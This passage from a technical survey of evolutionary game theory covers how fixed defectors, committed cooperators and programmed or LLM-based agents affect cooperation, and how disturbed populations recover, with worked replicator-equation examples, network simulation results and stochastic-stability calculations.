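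If g is at most l, no equilibrium that is robust to small private differences in payoffs includes any cooperation. A larger l, which helps cooperation when records are reliable, therefore hurts it when players can edit them. In the running example, where g equals l, neither GrimK nor editable records can support robust cooperation.

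## Fixed players who protect cooperation

Theorems about large populations show that fixed defectors make cooperation between anonymous strangers almost impossible. But fixed defectors can sustain cooperation between partners who stay together for a whole match. Committed cooperators can also help, but how much depends on how the other players learn.

### Defectors who cannot do otherwise

Some individuals defect because they are unable to cooperate, such as animals that are too young or too ill to help. Biologists call them phenotypic defectors. They may carry genes for cooperation but be unable to act on them. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999) brought them into the debate about image scoring in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*. Sherratt and Roberts (2001) applied the idea to repeated games between the same partners, and Fishman (2003) returned to reputations. In these models,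 phenotypic defectors keep conditional cooperators better off than unconditional ones.

In the running example, a fixed share d of defectors gives TFT the same lead of 9d over ALLC that it has under continual mutation. But mutation also keeps adding ALLC players through random choice, while fixed defectors let ALLC die out. If d is 2%, the ratio of ALLC to TFT players halves about every four units of time, and TFT players earn only slightly less, 19.58 instead of 20.

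Errors make it harder for fixed defectors to protect cooperation, because errors give ALLC an advantage over TFT. The table shows the mixture of ALLC and TFT that the replicator equation reaches with a 1% error rate when a fixed share of the population always defects.

| Fixed defectors | ALLC's share of the other players | What the other players earn | Would one of them gain by switching to ALLD? |
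|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 19.8 | yes |
| 2% | 80% | 19.2 | yes |
| 5% | 58% | 18.2 | no, but only just |
| 10% | 20% | 16.7 | no |
| 13% | none | 15.8 | no |

Defectors making up 2% of the population are enough to protect cooperation when players never make mistakes, but a 1% error rate raises the requirement to about 5%. Beyond that, more defectors mostly lower everyone's payoff.

Partner choice may protect cooperation better than fixed defectors do. In the image scoring simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, 52% of play was cooperative when players met at random. Adding fixed defectors raised that share somewhat, but letting players choose their partners raised it to 96% without any fixed defectors.

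### Variation that makes cooperation worth a try

Tit-for-tat (TFT) and always-cooperate (ALLC) earn the same payoff when nobody defects. Fixed defectors help cooperation by giving TFT an advantage over ALLC. In 2004, John McNamara, Zoltan Barta and Alasdair Houston showed that variation among players can also support cooperation when there is no such tie.

In this game, two players meet for at most N rounds, and the first defection ends the match. A strategy is the number of rounds a player will cooperate before defecting. If everyone cooperates for n rounds, a player does better by cooperating for only n − 1, so cooperation unravels until everyone defects in the first round.

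Now suppose that N is 10, the payoffs are Axelrod's, and a share v of the population would cooperate in all ten rounds while everyone else defects immediately. A player who defects in round 1 earns 5 from a cooperative partner and 1 from any other. One who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 from a cooperative partner and 0 from any other, so trying cooperation either gains 27 points or loses 1. It is better on average if 32v > 5v + (1 − v), which means v must be above 1/28, or about 3.6%.

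In McNamara and colleagues' model, variety came from mutation: offspring sometimes stopped cooperating one round earlier or later than their parent. Hardly anyone cooperated below a critical mutation rate, but above it the population cooperated for most of the match, whatever it had started from. The critical rate was lower when the game mattered less for an individual's lifetime reproduction, because selection then removed less of the variety. Errors in decision-making had much the same effect as mutation. Cooperation did not evolve if players met someone new every round.

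*Variation and the response to variation* (2010) connects this to partner choice. If partners differ and players can leave them, players benefit from being choosy, and uncooperative players lose out because others reject them.

### Committed cooperators and the replicator equation

Players who always cooperate, whatever their payoff, can change how a population behaves because others sometimes copy them and they never copy anyone else. They can do this even though defectors can exploit them and, in a one-round dilemma, their presence does not narrow the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting.

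Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, worked this out for a population in which players copy a role model with probability proportional to the role model's fitness. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures how much the game matters. Let x be the share of cooperators among ordinary players, and let there be y committed cooperators for each ordinary player, so that they make up y/(1 + y) of the whole population. Up to a positive factor that only sets the speed,

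$$\dot{x} = (1-x)\,\bigl[\,x(\pi_C-\pi_D) + y\,\pi_C\,\bigr]$$

where π_C and π_D are the fitness of cooperators and defectors. The first term in the bracket is the usual replicator equation. The second is the stream of defectors who copy a committed cooperator. Adding a constant to every payoff no longer leaves the outcome alone, because this second term depends on the cooperators' absolute fitness.

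**A one-round dilemma.** Take the running example's payoffs, scaled so that g = l = 1/2. In a population of cooperators, a defector has fitness 1 + w/2 and a cooperator has fitness 1. With w = 0.1, players copy each defector 5% more often than each cooperator. One committed cooperator for every 20 ordinary players offsets this exactly. In general all ordinary players end up cooperating if

$$y \ge wg.$$

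Below this level, ordinary players settle on a mixture of cooperation and defection.

**A coordination game.** In a stag hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 1/2, and cooperating with a defector −1/2. Without committed players, cooperation spreads only if more than half of the population already cooperates. Committed cooperators lower this tipping point and keep a few ordinary players cooperating even when most defect. As the number of committed cooperators grows, the low-cooperation state and the tipping point move closer until they merge and disappear. For w = 0.49, this happens at y ≈ 0.057, when about 19% of ordinary players cooperate. Above that value of y, the population can only move to full cooperation.

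| Committed cooperators needed, as a share of the whole population | w = 0.1 | w = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| One-round dilemma | 4.8% | 20% |
| Stag hunt | 0.7% | 5% |

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, give y ≈ 0.06 for the same stag hunt under strong selection. For the dilemma they give y = 0.5, where the equation's other solution disappears. But that solution already stops mattering at y = 0.245, where it passes x = 1. The 20% in the table comes from this lower value.

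If the committed players leave, cooperation continues in the stag hunt because it is by then a best reply. In the dilemma, ordinary players were earning less by cooperating all along, so defection starts to spread once the first defector appears.

Masuda's results hardly changed when committed players cooperated unconditionally only 90% of the time and otherwise copied others like everyone else. The number of committed players mattered much more.

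### When committed cooperators do little, or backfire

Committed cooperators can convert others in the dilemma only if players sometimes copy those who do worse than themselves. Under the Fermi imitation rule, which Nowak's simulations also use, Cardillo and Masuda found no tipping point in the dilemma. Committed players drew some others into cooperating, and the number grew smoothly, but it was close to zero under strong selection.

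Under this rule, the stag hunt still had a tipping point, at about 7% of the whole population for β = 1 and 29% for β = 10. At β = 100 it had no tipping point, and the starting point determined the outcome.

In the hawk-dove game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner, committed cooperators can make everyone else less cooperative. Suppose the payoff is 3/2 for defecting against a cooperator and 1/2 for cooperating with a defector, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection still at 1 and 0. Under strong selection, the population settles with half of all players cooperating. If 10% are committed cooperators, defectors exploit them, so only 44% of the others cooperate and the overall share of cooperators stays at half.

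In the dilemma, the effect of committed players can depend on the network. When a few players had far more neighbours than the rest, cooperation rose sharply once more than a quarter of players were committed, even with β = 10. Cardillo and Masuda did not find the same pattern with average payoffs, so the rise appears to depend on summing payoffs over all neighbours, which gives well-connected players a large advantage.

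### A month of repeated games

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment long enough to test whether real populations contain committed cooperators. They recruited 113 people online and brought them back on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Each day participants played 20 matches of exactly ten rounds, with a new random and anonymous partner each time. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1 points, so g = l = 1. Ninety-four people finished, each playing about 375 matches.

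Backward reasoning predicts that cooperation unravels in a match with a known end, since players defect in the last round, then in the second-to-last, and so on. Mao and colleagues found that first defections did come earlier from one day to the next until day 7. After that, they could detect no further change, and overall cooperation never fell below 84%.

The reason seems to be a minority of 36 people, just under 40% of those who finished. In at least 80% of their matches from day 7 on, they cooperated until the partner defected and then defected for the rest of the match. This lowered their earnings. If one of them met a partner who defected from round 9, they earned 44 points and the partner 50. From the second day on, they earned clearly less than the others every day. In an exit survey, 38 people described such a strategy, including 33 of the 36.

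Mao and colleagues then simulated 100 players, some of whom always followed this rule while the rest learned which round to defect in. With no resilient cooperators, players ended up defecting from round 1. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, the learners most often chose to defect from round 9, and cooperation was still stable after 4,000 matches. The critical share of resilient cooperators needed to sustain cooperation was around 10%.

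A short calculation reproduces that figure. Suppose all the learners defect from round 1:

- A player who does the same earns 34 from a resilient cooperator and 30 from another learner.
- A player who cooperates until the last round earns 52 and 28.

Waiting is better if 18α > 2(1 − α), where α is the share of resilient cooperators, so α must be above 10%. Longer matches would lower this threshold, because a player could gain more from a cooperative partner while still risking only one round. At α = 40%, the same comparison rules out a population in which all learners defect from round 8 or earlier. In the experiment, the other players first defected in round 8.2 on average.

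The resilient players have to retaliate. If they always cooperated, the learners would do best to defect on them from the first round.

It is unclear how far the 40% carries over to other settings. Cooperation on the first day was unusually high, above 80% in opening rounds, and participants could work out that they would probably meet the same people again. Some of the 36 told Mao and colleagues that cooperating was in their own long-run interest, so perhaps not all of them were committed in the strict sense. Nobody has varied the share of such people in a human population to see whether cooperation collapses when that share falls below 10%.

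### Programmed agents

Experimenters cannot easily recruit committed people, but they can program committed agents, which has led to a literature on mixed populations of people and agents. The main question in this literature is whether the agents should cooperate with everyone.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of agent in a one-round dilemma among people who learn by the Fermi rule. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate. "Discriminatory" agents cooperate only with people who cooperate, and the paper assumes that these agents always recognise cooperators.

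In the donation game, Samaritan agents leave the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators at c, so they can promote cooperation only by being imitated. The general formula implies that everyone cooperates if the agents' share of the population exceeds 1 − e^(−βc), a threshold that does not depend on the benefit b.

Discriminatory agents work the other way round. Nobody can learn a new action from them, because each agent does whatever the person it meets does. They change payoffs instead. Cooperating still costs c at every meeting, but if a share α of partners are such agents, it also brings in αb. It therefore pays if

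$$\alpha > c/b,$$

which is the same condition as for meeting one's own kind with probability α. If the agents misread people 10% of the time, the requirement in the running example rises from 33% to 42%.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the equations for a very large population give these long-run shares of people who cooperate:

| Selection strength β | 10% Samaritan | 10% discriminatory | 40% Samaritan | 40% discriminatory |
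|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all | none | all | all |
| 1 | 6% | none | 39% | all |
| 5 | below 0.1% | none | 0.5% | all |

Fewer Samaritan agents than discriminatory agents are needed when β is below about 0.4, and more are needed when it is higher. Simulations by Booker and colleagues with 100 people gave similar results. On a square lattice and on networks with a few highly connected players, Samaritan agents promoted cooperation when selection was weak but had little effect when it was strong.

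*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) extends the comparison to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Unconditionally fair agents were more effective when split between proposers and receivers than when all had the same role. Discriminating agents outperformed both arrangements with far fewer agents, especially under strong selection.

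Programmed agents that contribute too little can even increase what the other players contribute. In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must reach a threshold of contributions or probably lose everything. In *The art of compensation*, groups often reached the threshold although their programmed agents rarely contributed, apparently because the adaptive players made up the difference. This is the reverse of the hawk-dove result. If there are too few adaptive players to reach the threshold alone, success depends on the agents.

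### How people respond to the agents

The case for Samaritan agents assumes that people copy a machine as readily as they copy a person. Booker and colleagues let these two rates differ. In their model, if people never copied agents, Samaritan agents would have no effect on cooperation in the dilemma, though discriminatory agents would be as effective as before.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how 1,152 participants reacted to agents built on large language models. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each round. They knew whether they were playing against people or machines. Always-cooperative agents kept every promise, yet people cooperated with them significantly less than with other people. Agents instructed to be fair while giving slightly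 more weight to their own interest drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke promises.

The survey answers suggest why. People who had played the cooperative agents were split over whether others would reciprocate or exploit them. Those who had played the fair agents expected most others to cooperate, and across the whole study this expectation was the best predictor of a person's own cooperation. This correlation could arise partly because people assume that others behave as they do.

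Wang and colleagues did not test agents that reward cooperators, because partners changed every round and the agents had no record of past play. Their result still makes it doubtful that people will follow an agent's example just because it is generous.

The reluctance to cooperate with machines is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in one-shot trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two alike. The number of agents needed to sustain cooperation may therefore differ between countries.

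## How far and how long a disturbed population strays

Even a temporary disturbance can do a lot of damage. Cooperation may collapse for a long time before it recovers, and a second disturbance may arrive in the meantime. An analyst needs to know how far the population strays at most, how long it stays away, and whether it crosses the boundary to another steady state.

### Fast and slow recovery

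The speed of recovery depends on whether mutants lose payoff against residents or against other mutants. For a resident strategy i and a mutant j, let r = V(i, i) − V(j, i) be the mutant's loss against residents and s = V(i, j) − V(j, j) its loss against other mutants.

If a share ε of the population uses j and the rest use i, the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot\varepsilon = -\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon s\bigr].$$

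In a strict state, r is positive for every mutant. If r is zero and s is positive, the state is only weakly stable. The table compares the two cases with all nonzero coefficients set to 1.

| | Strict state (r = s = 1) | Weakly stable state (r = 0, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for mutants to fall from 10% to 1% | 2.4 | 92 |
| Time for mutants to fall from 1% to 0.1% | 2.3 | 902 |
| Mutants' share under a steady inflow of 0.0001 per unit of time | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

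In the strict state, each tenfold fall in the mutants' share of the population takes about the same time. In the weakly stable state, each takes about ten times as long as the one before, because mutants meet each other less often as they become rarer.

A steady inflow m of mutants holds their share of the population at about m/r in a strict state and about √(m/s) in a weakly stable one. Reducing the inflow to a hundredth of its size therefore reduces the mutants' share to a hundredth in a strict state, but only to a tenth in a weakly stable one.

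The hawk-dove game has weakly stable states of this kind. Suppose the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4/3 for defecting on a cooperator and 2/3 for cooperating with a defector. If every resident cooperates with probability 2/3, cooperating and defecting both yield 8/9 against residents, so r is zero for every mutant. A mutant that always defects has an s of 4/9, and its share of the population takes about 208 units of time to fall from 10% to 1%. A mutant that always cooperates has an s of 1/9, and the same fall takes about 832 units.

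In the running example, ALLD's share among TFT players falls from 10% to 1% in only 0.15 units. But strict states can also recover slowly, because r may be tiny if a mutant differs from the residents only after a rare mistake. With r = s = 0.01, the same fall takes 240 units, longer than in the weakly stable state in the table.

### When a disturbance grows before it shrinks

If there is only one resident strategy and payoffs depend only on the shares of strategies, rare mutants with positive r cannot grow before they shrink. To first order, the share of each mutant j follows

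$$\dot\varepsilon_j = -r_j\,\varepsilon_j .$$

No other mutant's share appears in this equation, because meetings between two mutants are too rare to matter. The matrix of the linearised replicator equation is therefore diagonal, with entries −r_j, so every small share shrinks from the start.

A "small" disturbance may have to be very small, however. In the earlier example of a joint invasion, each of two mutants loses 0.1 against residents but earns 20 when it meets the other. If the two are equally common, both shrink when each makes up less than about 1% of the population and grow when each makes up more.

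A tiny disturbance can grow at first only if a change in one quantity pushes another away from its steady value. In models of cooperation, the second quantity is often reputation. A few undeserved bad labels can make people refuse to help, and so reduce cooperation long after the original errors. In *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (Melbinger, Cremer and Frey, 2010), the second quantity is population size. Cooperation can rise temporarily in a growing population if random fluctuations at the start are large enough that their amplification outweighs the cheaters' advantage.

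In 1997, the ecologists Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell introduced a measure of this effect called reactivity, the fastest rate at which the distance from a stable steady state can initially grow after a small disturbance. *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* explains that reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of (M + Mᵀ)/2, where M is the matrix of the linearised equations. If reactivity is positive, some disturbances grow before they shrink.

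For example, let x be the shortfall in cooperation and y the excess of bad reputations, both measured from the steady state:

$$\dot x = -x + 10y,\qquad \dot y = -2y.$$

On its own, each would shrink steadily, at rates of 1 and 2. The coupling of 10 means that bad reputations reduce cooperation. If the disturbance consists of y = 1 and x = 0, the shortfall in cooperation is

$$x(t)=10\,(e^{-t}-e^{-2t}).$$

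It reaches 2.5 at t = ln 2, or about 0.7, then falls below 1 at about t = 2.2 and below 0.1 at about t = 4.6. The state is stable, but a disturbance of size 1 has caused a displacement of 2.5. The matrix and its symmetric part are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{M+M^{T}}{2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&5\\5&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives a reactivity of about 3.5. With these decay rates, reactivity is positive whenever the coupling exceeds about 2.8.

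Reactivity describes only the first instant after a disturbance. Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008), in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations*, mention related indices for the extent and duration of an excursion. A useful measure is the amplification envelope, which *Transient Instability and Patterns of Reactivity in Diffusive-Chemotaxis Soil Carbon Dynamics* defines as the largest displacement any disturbance can produce at each moment, relative to its initial size. In the example, the envelope peaks at about 2.6 times the initial disturbance.

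Reactivity also depends on the units of measurement. Measuring y in units a tenth as large reduces the coupling from 10 to 1, and the system no longer counts as reactive, although the same disturbance lowers cooperation by as much as before. A study of cooperation should therefore report the loss of cooperation alongside any index.

In ecology, Yang, Coyte and colleagues (2023) found in *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* that reactivity can predict species extinction better than stability does when disturbances are frequent. The reason, that a population still recovering from one disturbance is more vulnerable to the next, also applies to cooperation.

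Habermann, Fahimipour and colleagues showed in *Functional motifs in food webs and networks* (2026) that a system is at least as reactive as any of its parts. If strategies and reputations form a reactive pair in a model, adding more variables therefore cannot remove that reactivity.

Coupling can also arise between strategies when several of them are resident. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2011), in *Le Chatelier principle in replicator dynamics*, asked whether the replicator equation obeys Le Chatelier's principle from chemistry, according to which a system in equilibrium counteracts a disturbance at once. Their answer for mixed populations is that it does not always do so, even when the equilibrium is stable. In one of their examples, three strategies each make up a third of the population and have these payoffs:

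| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 1 + q | 1 − q |
| Strategy 2 | 1 + q | 0 | 1 − q |
| Strategy 3 | 1 + q | 1 − q | 0 |

The mixture is stable for any q between 0 and 1. If q is above about 0.87, however, the mixture is not evolutionarily stable, and some small disturbances grow at first, though here by at most about 15%. Allahverdyan and Galstyan exclude disturbances that introduce new strategies, so their result does not conflict with the one for a single resident strategy.

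### Mutants who do well until their records catch up

Clark and colleagues simulated an excursion with the players' records as the second quantity. Players survive each round with probability 0.9, 10% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections, and g = 0.4 and l = 2.8. The residents use GrimK with K = 5 (Grim5), and about 90% of them have good records. Then 5% of the population switches to Grim1 with clean records. Each strategy's share of the newborns is proportional to its current population share times its average payoff.

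A Grim1 player cooperates only if neither player has a recorded defection. About 53% of the residents have between one and four recorded defections. They cooperate with a newly arrived Grim1 mutant, who defects and earns 1.4. In the first round, the mutants therefore earn about 1.11 on average and the residents about 0.71.

This lead does not last, because each defection goes on the mutant's record and residents stop cooperating with the mutant after the fifth. Among the residents, a newborn Grim1 player has an expected lifetime payoff of about 5.3, compared with 8.1 for a newborn Grim5 player. In the simulation, the share of players who used Grim5 and had good records fell at first. It began to recover once the mutants' payoffs dropped, and the mutants died out. If the simulation had stopped after the first few rounds, the invasion would have appeared successful.

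Clark and colleagues found similar results with Grim9 mutants, except that these mutants never earned more than the residents, even at the start. They also found that a longer-lived Grim8 population, in which 61% of players had good records, recovered from both Grim3 and Grim13 mutants.

### Crossing into another steady state

A population may end up in a different steady state even if everyone keeps using the same strategy. Clark and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for this case. They call one distribution of records more favourable than another if, for every number k below K, at least as many players have k or fewer recorded defections. If everyone uses GrimK, then

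- a population that starts with more favourable records than the most cooperative steady state converges to that state, and
- a population that starts with less favourable records than the least cooperative steady state converges to that one.

The proof relies on better records today leading to better records tomorrow, since players with good records cooperate more and receive more cooperation. If there is only one steady state, the population converges to it from any starting point. If there are several, the theorem does not determine what happens between the best and the worst.

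Grim2 has three steady states when players survive each round with probability 0.8 and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. The shares of players with good records in these states are 0.986, 0.918 and 0.647. The highest and lowest states are stable, and the middle one is the boundary between them. With g = 0.3 and l = 4, following the rule is strictly optimal in all three, so players' incentives do not bring a population back from the lowest state to the highest.

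Suppose a record-keeping fault gives bad records to a random 9% of the population in the highest state. In the model, the share of players with good records then returns to 0.986. If the fault affects 10%, the share falls to 0.647, the lowest state. Both players have good records in 97% of matches in the highest state, but in only 42% of matches in the lowest.

Twenty rounds after the fault, the two populations are still similar, with about 92% of players having good records in the first and about 91% in the second. Both are close to the middle state, where change is very slow. The first population takes more than 100 rounds to come within one percentage point of 98.6%, although a player lives for only five rounds on average. It would be hard to predict such a slow recovery from the largest drop in good records, which was about nine points.

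In the earlier example with lives of 1,000 rounds and K = 361, the steady state with 70% good records is also a middle one. With almost no noise, there is another steady state with close to 100% good records.

Another way to describe the boundary is to measure the share of starting points that lead to each steady state. *Reactive Strategies* (2014) does this for error-prone versions of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and GTFT, which cooperate with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the replicator equation, about 82% of starting mixtures lead to a population of 87% generous reciprocators and 13% near-unconditional cooperators. The rest lead to near-universal defection.

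This percentage differs from the invasion barrier, which measures the distance to the boundary in one direction, for one mutant. A steady state may attract most starting points and still lie close to the boundary in the direction disturbances usually push the population.

### Recovery tests on networks

On networks, there is usually no formula for the boundary, so researchers let a simulated population settle and then change some players' strategies. The results depend heavily on whose strategies they change.

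In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci placed 10,000 players on scale-free networks, where a few players, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. Switching a few random players had no effect, but switching one to five cooperating hubs to defection could make defection spread in waves. When players copied more successful neighbours in proportion to their lead, cooperation did not return to its earlier level within 6,000 steps in about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs and about a third of the runs of the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as the hawk-dove game. When players always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, a tenth of the runs in both games failed to recover.

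Some of these runs might have recovered later, because cooperation also fell at the start of undisturbed runs and sometimes came back so late that the researchers extended the runs to 20,000 steps. The recovery tests also used simultaneous updating, which probably made some of the collapses more likely. If everyone copies the neighbour with the highest payoff at the same moment, all of a defecting hub's neighbours can turn into defectors at once. If players update one at a time, the first few to switch lower the hub's payoff, so fewer others copy it.

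When players compared average payoffs per neighbour instead of totals, the same disturbances had no noticeable effect. But cooperation was already much lower in this case, because hubs no longer earned more just by having more neighbours.

Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007), in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, used a real coauthorship network of 942 scientists. Switching one player's strategy did not disturb the population, so they switched a well-connected cooperator and all of its cooperating neighbours to defection. Where cooperation had been high, it sometimes fell sharply but then tended to return to its earlier level, at a speed that varied between runs. Where it had been lower, it fluctuated more, and some runs ended with more cooperation than before.

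Players can recover from much larger disturbances if they can also change partners. In *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi, 2009), 1,000 players played a hawk-dove game and could break links with unsatisfactory neighbours. Once cooperation was established, the 30% of cooperators with the most links all switched to defection at once.

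The outcome depended on T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (mutual cooperation yields 1), and on how often a player due to update tried to change partners instead of strategy.

| T | Changing partners in 20% of updates | Changing partners in 50% or 80% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | all runs recovered | all runs recovered |
| 1.9 | half the runs ended in universal defection | runs recovered, after cooperation had fallen below 10% |

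The researchers concluded that cooperation was extremely stable in this model. The runs with T = 1.9 only partly fit that description, because a fall in cooperation to below one player in ten is severe even if the population later recovers.

### Populations that only seem to have settled

Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated matches with a known last round. Cooperation always died out in the end, but the population could first seem to converge, with partial cooperation lasting for a long time, which he called "pseudo convergence". He argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because its restricted list of strategies created many cooperative equilibria and removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects.

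A growing mutant is easy to overlook while it is rare. If its share starts at one in a million and grows at a rate of 0.1, it takes 92 units of time to reach 1%, so the population appears unchanged in a run that stops after 50 units. Similar delays may occur in Nachbar's matches as cooperation unravels from the last round, because each new strategy has to grow from whatever small share it has left when it begins to spread.

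Looking for shares that have stopped changing does not solve the problem, because some steady states attract the population from one side only. Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, call these semistable. Their model includes groups of three in which, for one set of payoffs, a player

- loses 0.1 by cooperating if the other two act alike, and
- gains 0.1 by cooperating if one of the others cooperates and the other defects.

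In a large population with a share x of cooperators, the other two act differently with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most one-half. The replicator equation is

$$\dot x = -0.4\,x(1-x)\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

The share of cooperators therefore falls from every value except 0, 1/2 and 1. In a population that starts with 60% cooperators, the share falls towards 50% and seems to stop there. If a disturbance then raises it to 51%, it returns to 50%, but if one lowers it to 49%, it eventually falls to zero.

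To detect such states, Chen and colleagues wait until the share has stopped changing, push it up and then down, and continue the calculation each time until it settles again. They report only states that persist after both pushes. The calculation after each push has to cover a long time. In the example, a population pushed to 49% is still at 48.9% after 100 units of time and needs about 900 to reach 40%.

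Testing only one size of disturbance is as risky as testing only one direction. *Return times and resilience* warns that a short return time after a small disturbance does not guarantee recovery from a large one. In the Grim2 example, a test with 5% bad records would miss the collapse at 10%. On scale-free networks, a test that switched random players would miss what happens when hubs switch.

In the hawk-dove model with changing partners, switching 30% of well-connected defectors to cooperation could turn a fully defecting population into a fully cooperative one at T = 1.9. Both states were therefore vulnerable to large disturbances at this value of T, so disturbing only the cooperative state gives an incomplete picture.

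Averages over runs can hide how far and how long each population strays. If half the runs end in universal defection and the other half recover fully, the average is 50% cooperation, although no run settled there. Luthi and colleagues therefore plotted ten individual runs for each setting instead of reporting averages. For the same reason, a study should report how many runs recovered, the lowest level of cooperation in each and how long each recovery took.

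Excluding runs that have not settled also makes it harder to tell how often a population leaves a state that looks stable. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of 5,000 players, random strategy changes could move a population from one stable state to another after an unpredictable delay, and such a move becomes more likely the longer a run lasts. To get reliable averages, they excluded runs that were not stable between steps 15,000 and 20,000. This is reasonable for describing the steady states, but it also removes runs that were changing state at the time. A study of robustness should count those runs separately.

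## Long-run survival in finite populations

In a finite population, no steady state lasts forever if mutation and chance can move the population out of it. Even a very stable cooperative state will eventually end through a run of unlikely imitations or enough mutants appearing at once, and so will universal defection. The last test therefore measures the share of time the population spends in each state over a very long period.

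### One mutant against a whole population

The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy spreads to the whole population. For a neutral mutant in a population of N players, it is 1/N, because without selection or further mutation one player's strategy eventually spreads to everyone by chance, and each player is equally likely to be that player.

Selection makes some steps likelier than others. Let γ_k be the chance that the number of mutants falls from k to k − 1, divided by the chance that it rises to k + 1. Under Nowak's imitation rule, γ_k = e^(βΔ), where Δ is the residents' lead in payoff when there are k mutants. The fixation probability, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* gives it, is then

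$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\gamma_1+\gamma_1\gamma_2+\dots+\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}}.$$

With no selection every γ is 1, the denominator is N, and the formula returns 1/N. In the running example with 100 players and β = 1 (applied to payoffs per round), it gives these values:

| Residents | Single mutant | Chance that the mutant's strategy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 4.7% |
| TFT | ALLC | 1% |
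| ALLC | ALLD | 64% |
| ALLC | TFT | 1% |
| TFT | ALLD | about 1 in 10³⁵ |
| ALLD | ALLC | below 1 in 10⁴⁴ |

A lone TFT player earns slightly less than the defectors around it, but seven TFT players earn more than the defectors. TFT therefore needs luck only to reach seven players, and it takes over almost five times as often as a neutral mutant would. This advantage depends on the payoffs. Baek and colleagues, who also used 100 players but a different game, put TFT's probability of taking over at only 1.3%.

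If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's strategy takes over or disappears before the next mutant arrives. The population then plays a single strategy nearly all the time and occasionally switches to another. The average time it stays with a strategy is inversely proportional to the chance that a mutant displaces it. *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2007) gives conditions under which this kind of calculation selects a single equilibrium for a broad class of imitation rules.

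If TFT and ALLD are the only strategies, the population spends all but about 1 part in 10³⁴ of its time at TFT.

### Counting simultaneous mutants

Stochastic stability is an older method that doesn't require fixation probabilities. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced it in 1990, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob developed it for finite populations in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not fall to zero as the mutation rate does.

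In the simplest version, each player chooses a best reply to what the others did in the previous period, except that with a small probability ε the player does the opposite. Without mutation, a population of 100 that starts at all TFT or all ALLD stays there. To leave, it needs enough mutants in one period to change the others' best reply:

- From all ALLD, six TFT players are enough. A defector who faces 6 TFT players and 93 defectors would earn 27 in total with TFT and 18 with ALLD.
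- From all TFT, it takes 95 defectors.

When ε is 1%, six or more mutants appear together about once in 1,900 periods, while the chance of 95 appearing together is about 1 in 10¹⁸² per period. TFT is therefore stochastically stable and ALLD is not. In two-strategy games like this one, the method selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose strategy does better against a population split equally between the two.

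A common objection is that the long run may be far too long to matter. With ε = 0.1%, the population takes about 900 million periods to leave ALLD. With 1,000 players, 56 of them have to switch together, which takes more than 10²³ periods even at ε = 1%.

One reply is that people mostly interact with a few others. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that local interaction can make the waiting time short even in a large population. Suppose the 1,000 players stand in a circle and each plays only with the two neighbours. A player with one TFT neighbour and one ALLD neighbour earns 19 with TFT and 3 with ALLD. Two adjacent TFT players therefore keep their strategy, and TFT spreads by one player in each direction every period. At ε = 1%, a pair of adjacent TFT players appears about every ten periods.

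Chance in imitation also shortens the wait because a single mutant may be enough, as with the 4.7% above. But the wait still grows exponentially with population size if the mutant initially earns less than the residents.

### Drift reverses the verdict

TFT comes out ahead in the mutant count only because the list of strategies omits ALLC. When everyone uses TFT or ALLC, the two earn the same, so both are best replies. If players break the tie at random in every period, the number of ALLC players varies around 50. About once in 300 periods it reaches 64 or more, just above the 17/27 threshold for defectors, and ALLD becomes everyone's best reply without any mutants.

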